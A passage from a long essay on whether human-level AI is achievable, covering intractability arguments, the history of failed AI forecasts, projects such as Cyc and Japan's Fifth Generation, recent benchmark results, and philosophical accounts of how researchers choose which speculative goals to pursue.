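Landgrebe and Smith could answer that intelligence is unlike steam power because an intelligent machine has to deal with a world full of complex systems, including people. Rapaport replies that people deal with that world using very incomplete models. He draws on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that models have to leave things out, since a thinker who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only mathematical proof provides. No human driver has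 that, and a more sensible test is whether the cars have fewer or less serious accidents than people do.

The book also argues that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Errors do grow this way in weather forecasting, where a forecast no longer matches the real weather after about two weeks. But the simulated weather still behaves like weather, with storms that form and pass over on the wrong days. A copy of a brain might drift from the original in the same harmless way and have different thoughts, or it might drift into something like a seizure. The comparison with weather doesn't settle which would happen.

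Natural selection is the clearest case of building something without a model of it, since it produced brains by preserving variations that worked. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that evolution is not a computer program, but programs can also work by trial and error. Developers write a neural network's training procedure, and the network acquires abilities that nobody has described mathematically.

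Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair, but we know that rockets work, whereas in 2023 he could only suggest alternatives that might work, such as combining machine learning with programs that reason explicitly about common sense. He also thought the argument might show, at best, that statistical learning by neural networks isn't enough by itself.

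### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues argue against the idea that learning is enough to produce a human-like AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build one by machine learning and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data pair situations with things a person might do in them, and contain no errors or bias. The method only has to work some of the time, and the AI it produces only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

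They call this problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia starts with a maximum program length K and a way of sampling pairs from a distribution D. The task is to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, described in n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. Random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. For example, if people might do either of two things out of eight possible, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may be small but must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they are at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, the required margin would be one in 10,000, so an AI that was right 25.01% of the time would pass.

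A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2^n is about 10^30. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to perform 2^n steps. Van Rooij and colleagues' "Ingenia theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

To prove it, they use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a number k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

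- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- Chance: no program of length at most k predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which statement is true. The extra term in the second statement is tiny. If c is one half and n is 10,000, it is 1/2^100, or less than one in 10^30. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, even though telling perfection from guesswork sounds easy. An efficient method for it would therefore give efficient methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, and the word "intractable" here relies on that belief.

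The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some efficient learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so chance is one half.
3. Run M on samples from this case to get an algorithm, and repeat this many times.
4. Test each algorithm on fresh samples and keep the best one.
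5. If the best algorithm does non-negligibly better than chance, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

If the true answer is "Perfect", a good program exists, so each run of M has a non-negligible probability of finding one that beats chance. Running M many times makes at least one success nearly certain. For example, if each run has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004. If the true answer is "Chance", a program of the permitted length can pass the test only through sampling error, which enough fresh samples make very unlikely. Every step is efficient, so M would give an efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result implies that M would also give efficient methods for that whole class of hard problems. If no such methods exist, as most computer scientists believe, M can't exist either.

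Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to make a human-like mind by learning, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They don't conclude that AGI is impossible in principle, but they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. On their view, AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. Dividing the work wouldn't help, because if engineers could efficiently learn the parts of human cognition and put them together, they could efficiently learn the whole.

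### The swapped distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. This matters in step 2, where the data M receives may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that is excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on arbitrary strings of bits. It shows only that, on the usual assumption about NP-hard problems, no efficient method can learn every distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

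If the argument worked, it would also rule out things that machines can already do. The mathematics does not depend on the behaviour being human, so one could substitute image recognition and conclude that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although a neural network did so in 2012. One could even conclude that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

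Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about logical formulas. Finding values that make a formula true is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all formulas. But some formulas are easy, such as those whose clauses all have at most two terms. To show that a particular formula is hard, one has to examine that formula. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people rarely produce random strings of letters.

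This also undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with any distribution may make it much harder.

The proof might be repairable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble information, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as arbitrary strings. Guerzhoy doubts this would be enough. People usually need pen and paper to do this, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the task may be like predicting the output of a secret code without the key. Neither a learning method nor another person could do that, so it is a poor test of human-like intelligence.

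A repaired proof would probably also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions that a learning method makes about what patterns to expect. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, which means it looks for the same local patterns all over an image. That bias helps with photographs but wouldn't help with arbitrary bits. In the extreme case, a method could ignore the data and print the right program. If human behaviour is computable, such a method exists, but nobody knows which program it should print.

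Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, although he doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which classifies sceptical arguments by the computational limits they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed and cites him. In a separate paper, van Rooij and Guest describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. That might still be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

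Children are a further difficulty for anyone who thinks learning human behaviour is intractable by any method, because they learn it in about twenty years from noisy and incomplete examples. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution has given children brains with the right biases. This is plausible, but it implies that human behaviour is learnable with the right biases, and the open question is whether engineers can find them.

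Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to methods that start from samples of behaviour. It wouldn't apply to emulating a brain from its wiring and physiology, because that uses different information.

### What the brain does not vouch for

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about modelling, their warning about unfamiliar situations still stands. A system that succeeds on cases like those in its training data may fail on others, so developers have to test it on those too. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, even if the Ingenia theorem fails. Probably no efficient method can learn everything, so a method's success at learning human behaviour depends on whether its biases fit that behaviour. Nobody has proved that the biases of today's neural networks do.

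The brain can't show whether a particular AI method will work, because the brain is the product of evolution and development. Natural selection acted on whole animals over hundreds of millions of years. Each human brain then grows from a single cell and keeps developing for years while the person moves around, handles things and deals with other people. A company that trains a neural network on text uses a different process, so the evidence that its method works has to come mainly from what the method has achieved so far.

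## The case from AI's record of missed goals

AI researchers have had the human brain as an example since the field began, yet for decades they missed the goals they announced. The brain was as good an example in the years when little worked as in the years of rapid progress, so no one could have used it to predict which kind was coming. A sceptic who argues this way can accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. The argument concerns method and schedule, which matter most to anyone paying for the research.

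### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a November 1957 talk that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He then made four forecasts for the next ten years, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

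| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for the real thing in the 1990s, but critics disagree about their value |
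| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Computer models are common in psychology, but most theories still take other forms |
| Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Machines still can't do all physical work, and people disagree about mental work |

Simon was right that a computer could beat the best human at chess, but it took forty years instead of ten and required a different method. He and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wanted programs to use rules of thumb, as they thought human players do. They estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second.

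In 1958 the three had argued that reaching these goals would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Their chess program wasn't yet fully debugged. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found early success and confident forecasts followed by little further progress. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start.

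Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. The programs still couldn't reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few that remained were very hard. A program that translates 90 of 100 sentences correctly may therefore represent much less than 90% of the work.

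Admirers also exaggerated what the programs had done. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had announced it in about AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but machines were not doing so in 1963.

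Two other researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon, even though no amount of climbing would get him there. Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that more of the same work will eventually reach it.

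Early success is still evidence. If a researcher can show that one method keeps working on harder problems, and that the resources it needs grow predictably, that is at least a reason to expect more progress.

Dreyfus thought progress in AI had stalled because computers lacked three human abilities. To illustrate the first, he quoted a chess player who said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then started working through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player couldn't have checked every piece and its defenders one by one, because people consider too few positions for that. He concluded that a player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole, and then "counts out" the alternatives, while computers could only count out. The other two abilities were telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental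 ones and tolerating ambiguity.

Digital computers could therefore manage rote association and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic. They would make only limited progress at chess, where the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. They could not manage everyday activities without explicit rules, such as understanding ordinary language in context.

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver encouraged them to keep trying to make gold. He left open the possibility of intelligent machines, but thought they would have to be computers of an entirely different sort, for which "the only existing prototype is the little-understood human brain". He accepted the brain as a natural example of intelligence, but used it to argue against the attempt to build intelligence with digital computers, since he believed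 that brains process information differently.

Dreyfus's conclusion was no more reliable than Simon's. He took about nine years of poor chess programs as a sign that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later MacHack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat him.

### Aeroplanes and rockets

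A more recent version of the argument allows for much more success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares AI research from 1956 onwards to hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, corresponds to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects it to transform economies and ordinary life, as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which requires rockets rather than better aeroplanes. Rockets share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles.

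Brooks adds that we don't know how hard the problem is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. If it were four times as wide, they might never be able to.

A planet's width matters so much because of the rocket equation. Suppose a rocket leaving Earth must weigh 15 times as much at launch as what reaches orbit. Doubling the planet's width doubles the speed needed for orbit, and the weight ratio grows exponentially with that speed. With the same kind of engine, the ratio would be 15², or 225, on a planet twice as wide as Earth, and 15⁴, or about 50,000, on one four times as wide. Two centuries ago nobody knew enough chemistry and physics to work this out, and Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about intelligence.

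The comparison explains Brooks's view better than it supports it, and he admits that he started with his beliefs and then found the analogy. A reader objects in a comment under his post that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there may be many useful systems between today's AI and human-level AI, each of which could teach researchers something about the mind. If so, the path to human-level AI may be more continuous than the path to the Moon. The analogy doesn't show whether Brooks or the reader is right.

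### Always about twenty years away

Forecasters besides Simon got dates wrong too. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He did not adjust dates for somewhat weaker or stronger AI.

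Experts made 62 of the predictions and non-experts made 33. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer dates in this range. A date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound important, and the researcher may well have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

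Experts also disagreed, often by fifty years, and their predictions were spread out much like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised, because people become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters almost never do. People are also better at estimating how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters nevertheless expected AI as soon as computers reached a certain speed, without showing that no new ideas would be needed.

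Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

By 2012, fifteen predictions had already failed, and these too looked much like the rest. This is less damning than it sounds, because only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed. A 1970 prediction that AI was sixty years away, for example, could not yet have failed.

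The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up the data, leaving 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other entries, and added some that were missing. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the predicted number of years until AI looks similar in predictions made before and after 2000, though it doesn't retest the original findings. Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. People who made public statements also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. The public record may therefore make the field look more overconfident than it was, since people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them.

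If forecasters say "about twenty years" no matter when they are asked, we can learn little from their forecasts about when AI will arrive, but that is no reason to think AI is further away.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Its researchers wanted to build computers that ran many processors in parallel and worked by logical deduction, as a basis for future AI. A programmer would enter facts and rules, for example that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, and the machine would work out the consequences.

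Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that the project involved an investment of ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed around 100 young engineers. A smaller follow-on project ended in March 1995.

The researchers reached their main technical target. Bibel (1992) reports in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the machines could perform 100 million logical inferences, or steps of deduction, per second. Nearly all the software was written in a single logic-based language, KL1, including most of the operating system, which had about 133,000 lines. Many computer scientists had thought logic too slow and too awkward for such work. Bibel, who admits he sympathised with the project from the beginning, calls it an "outstanding success". He also says its economic impact in 1992 was probably close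 to zero.

Tick (1992), another friendly observer, had worked at the project's research centre. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, he writes that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. Tick himself thought the best result was the people. The centre brought together engineers from rival companies, connected them with universities and foreign researchers, and produced an unusually large number of PhDs.

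Whether the method failed depends on what the goal was. The researchers used it to build a fast parallel machine for logic, on time, so it succeeded if that was the goal. It failed if the goal was a commercially successful computer, because ordinary microprocessors improved every year. Bibel concedes that by the time a specialised machine is ready, general-purpose ones may have become fast enough to cancel its advantage. The method also fell short as a route to AI, because a machine that deduces quickly still needs premises to deduce from.

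Supporters have tended to describe the goal in ways that favour the project. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, write that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its main purpose was basic research to benefit the international community. Bibel says that the first report included a vision of knowledge-based computing for political reasons and that the public mistook this for the final target. Both may be right, but a vision that helps win public money is part of what the sponsors pay for, so it seems fair to judge the project partly by it.

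### Cyc

Bibel also credits the Japanese project with prompting other countries to set up research centres, including the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Texas. Douglas Lenat started Cyc at MCC in 1984 as an attempt to give a computer common sense. Lenat thought that AI programs failed outside narrow subjects because they lacked knowledge too obvious for anyone to put in a book, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they die. He planned for his staff to enter such facts by hand in a logical language until Cyc had enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

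In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need about 250,000 rules. The project moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and was still running when he died in 2023. Yuxi Liu's history, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cycorp sold software to companies and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to educate itself by reading.

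Lenat's schedule was wrong, but a longer one probably wouldn't have saved the project. Cyc's assertions came to outnumber the rules he had expected to need by more than 100 to 1, and the project still hadn't succeeded. The goal turned out to be more reachable by a different method. Language models now answer many everyday common-sense questions, which they learned to do from text, without anyone writing out the rules. They also make mistakes that are hard to trace, whereas Cyc can show each step of its reasoning. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI needs both approaches.

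### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI has recently met several goals much sooner than its critics expected. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a test of small games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions that allow a fair comparison. It scored 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's own features for managing its working context, which shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

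FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the research organisation Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

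Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model the mind covers all such systems, but they also object separately to benchmarks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* gives several examples of tests that turned out to measure something other than ability. One is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on this test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce published solutions from memory.

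Remembered answers raise the score by giving models credit for ability they may not have, while some of the flawed problems lower it by rejecting programs that work. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test with private code, compared with over 70% on the old one, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder.

Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems with multiple-choice tests and Chatbot Arena. Some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which suggests they had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make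 it their target.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves AGI impossible, since a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. But they expect that continually renewed tests, with material that developers can't train on, will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test, because it scores models on unpublished games. Its results therefore count against that expectation but don't refute it, because developers can train models on similar public games, and a small game with fixed rules is much simpler than the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

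Whether AGI has arrived is a separate dispute. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Marcus disputes that AGI has arrived. Part of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. High scores on games and mathematics problems won't satisfy anyone who, like Hassabis, wants a system to rediscover general relativity from the physics of 1910.

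### Dreyfus's claims today

Dreyfus also made forecasts, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his criticism as one of five predictions. His boldest claim was that digital computers couldn't handle activities without explicit rules. Computers now translate ordinary prose, answer riddles and recognise distorted images. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, says that neural networks outperform humans in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all but problem solving. "Outperform" is debatable for translation, since good judges can disagree about which version is better, but the task is clearly not intractable. The FrontierMath results have since weakened the case for treating problem solving as an exception.

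Some of Dreyfus's claims about robots have also held up poorly. He argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, and the MIT researcher Seymour Papert ridiculed this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). By 2024 a DeepMind robot was beating beginners at the game.

Dreyfus was closer to right about the methods of his time. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, distinguish researchers who had computers manipulate symbols by logical rules from those who simulated networks of neurons that learn. Dreyfus's 1965 criticism was mainly about rules and symbols, and most recent progress has come from networks. Wollowski notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions. The program also searches through possible moves, and this combination is similar to Dreyfus's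 account of a chess player who zeroes in and then counts out moves.

He wrongly thought that this would take a different kind of computer. He quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine whose components don't individually perform "simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of the units in many neural networks, yet these networks run on ordinary digital chips. The chips carry out each multiplication by an exact rule, without anyone having to write a rule for recognising a face.

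Dreyfus's account of human thought is harder to test in this way. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov showed that a machine could win at chess largely by searching through possible moves, but it didn't show that Kasparov played that way.

The first-step fallacy applies to neural networks as much as to the programs of 1965. Games and mathematics problems have definite rules or answers, so it is easy to score a system and train it by trial and error. Much paid work has no definite rules or answers. A manager may not learn for years whether she hired the right person, and will never find out how the other candidates would have done. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are therefore weaker evidence about jobs like hers than about programming, where a computer can often check the result within minutes.

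## The case for pursuing goals not known to be possible

Unlike AGI, which has the brain as a natural example, a speculative goal has nothing comparable, so a funder might refuse to pay for work on one until somebody shows that it is possible. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objecting that only research on an idea can supply the guarantee that people want before they allow the research.

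Feyerabend is right that evidence about an untried idea usually has to come from trying it. But this is true of every untried idea, and nobody can try them all, so funders and researchers need a way to choose among goals without knowing which are possible. Philosophers of science have mostly written about choosing theories to work on, but their arguments also apply to choosing goals, because "this method will reach the goal" is itself a hypothesis.

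### Judging an idea by its recent pace

The modern distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it comes from Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems in total, but that it is always rational to work on the approach that has recently been solving problems fastest.

Suppose an old theory has solved 200 problems in a century but only two in the past ten years, while a new theory has solved 15, all in the past ten years. By Laudan's standards, scientists should accept the old theory but can reasonably work on the new one. His own example is chemistry in John Dalton's time, when the established theory, that each element bonds more readily with some elements than others, had a century of support. Dalton's atomic theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine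 in fixed ratios, so chemists could start working out relative atomic weights straight away. A chemist who pursued only the best-supported theory would have ignored Dalton's. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that pursuing only the best-supported theory misses the point of pursuit.

Laudan's rule can't guide the first people to take up an idea, because a new idea has no record of progress. Fischer adds that a neglected idea may progress slowly only because nobody is working on it. Fast progress may also not last, as it didn't in machine translation.

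Particle physicists have the opposite difficulty. They discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found no new fundamental particle since. Their programme looks slow over the past decade but very successful over the past century, and Laudan didn't specify which period to use. A more powerful collider might also change the pace again. People who disagree about a programme also tend to disagree about which problems matter, so they may never agree on the count. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticises the rule using a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing, where this sort of difficulty arose.

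Recent progress therefore suggests that a goal is promising but is not a complete test. Whitt suggested in 1992 that a good analogy can be a reason to start work on a new idea. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which physicists understood well. The parts matched clearly, with a heavy centre and light bodies orbiting far away, and enough remained unknown about the atom for the comparison to suggest new work. Analogies for speculative goals are often much less helpful. Brooks's comparison of human-level AI to a Moon landing, for example, doesn't suggest anything to measure.

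Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that utopian goals are not worth pursuing. He called a goal utopian if we can show that it is unattainable, if its supporters can't say clearly what it is, or if nobody could tell when they had reached it. A speculative goal need not be utopian, because nobody has shown that it is unattainable and its supporters may be able to describe it precisely enough to recognise success.

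### How long to wait

Imre Lakatos proposed a different test in work including *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He thought of a research programme as a core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact.

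Astronomers, for example, found that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but it turned out not to exist.

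A programme with a practical goal can be judged in much the same way. When a team misses a milestone, it can revise its method and predict what the revised method will achieve. If some of these predictions come true, the team has learned something about how to reach the goal. A team that can only explain why it missed the milestone probably hasn't learned much about how to reach the goal.

Feyerabend objected, in a 1970 essay published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, that Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover. Lakatos accepted that such a programme can recover, so its supporters can always reply that the recovery hasn't come yet. Cyc's supporters, for example, could always have asked for another million facts. Any fixed limit would be arbitrary, because if waiting ten years is reasonable, it is hard to see why waiting eleven would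 not be.

Lakatos answered that he had not meant to set a limit. People may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it has done and how risky their choice is, but journals may refuse their papers and foundations their funding. Feyerabend thought that this conceded the argument, since a standard that allows a scientist to do anything doesn't guide her. Motterlini (2013) recounts that Feyerabend began *Against Method* after Lakatos suggested at a party that they publish it together with a reply by Lakatos. Lakatos died in February 1974 without having written the reply.

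Feyerabend's objection is stronger against a rule for individual scientists than against a rule for funders. A funder can justifiably end a programme's grant without proving that the programme is hopeless, as long as the money would probably do more good elsewhere. That judgement depends on costs as well as evidence.

### Peirce's economy of research

*Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes a note from 1879 in which Peirce, an American philosopher, built an economic model for selecting research projects. Wible thinks one could argue that the note was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

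Peirce started from the fact that hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he remarks that proposing a hypothesis "commits us to nothing", whereas testing one uses up time, energy and money that could have produced other ideas. He had made a similar point in 1901, in a passage reprinted as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013). Several able people may have to spend their whole working lives disproving a single hypothesis.

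He therefore preferred hypotheses that are easy to refute if they are false. In *§22. The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* he says that being easy to refute far outweighs "the trifling merit of being likely". Suppose two hypotheses explain the same thing. One is probably right but would take ten years to test. The other has only a 10% chance of being right, but a one-month experiment would settle it. Testing the unlikely hypothesis first takes a month and has a one in ten chance of saving ten years, so on average it saves a year of work for a month's work.

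Speculative goals tend to do badly by this standard, because a failed attempt usually shows only that one method didn't work, and supporters can move on to another. On Peirce's view, a programme is more attractive if it makes an early claim that would quickly be shown false if the method were wrong.

Peirce also had a rule for dividing a budget among studies, given in *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online edition of one of his texts. As researchers learn more about a subject, further knowledge becomes less valuable and costs more to get. Under the rule, they start with the study that offers the best return and continue until it offers no more than the first steps of another. They then carry on with both, keeping their returns equal, until a third is worth starting.

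### Dividing researchers between goals

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) uses similar reasoning to argue that a community should put some of its people on long shots. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. But only model-building would have worked, and they never find the structure. Each chemist makes a sensible choice, but together their choices leave no one building models.

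Kitcher describes a method's chance of success by a function such as

p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here n is the number of people working on it, p is the ceiling that the chance of success approaches as more people join, and k measures how quickly it gets there. Each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before. For a speculative goal, the ceiling has to account for the chance that the goal is possible at all. If the goal has a 20% chance of being possible, and the method would then have a 50% chance of reaching it given enough people, the ceiling is 10%.

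Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two equally valuable goals. The chance of reaching the likelier goal with n researchers is 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)), and the chance of reaching the long shot is 0.1(1 − e^(−n/20)). Under Peirce's rule, some researchers should work on the long shot even though the likelier goal's ceiling is six times as high. The first 36 should join the likelier goal, because each adds more there than the first person would add to the long shot. The likelier goal is then crowded enough that the 37th researcher adds slightly more to the long shot. Since the two goals now offer about the same return, the remaining 64 people should split evenly between them, for a total of 68 on the likelier goal and 32 on the long shot.

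Kitcher's formula gives the same answer. With N researchers, the best number for the likelier goal is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

which is (5 + 1.79)/0.1, or about 68. Kitcher derived it for two methods that can't both succeed, but it also works for two separate goals, because the expected number of goals reached is just the sum of the two chances.

| On the likelier goal | On the long shot | Expected number of goals reached |
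|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 68 | 32 | 0.660 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.643 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.099 |

Moving 32 people to the long shot raises its chance of success from zero to 8.0%, and lowers the likelier goal's chance only from 59.6% to 58.0%. The long shot therefore gets about a third of the staff, even though it will probably fail. If there were only 36 researchers in total, none would be assigned to it.

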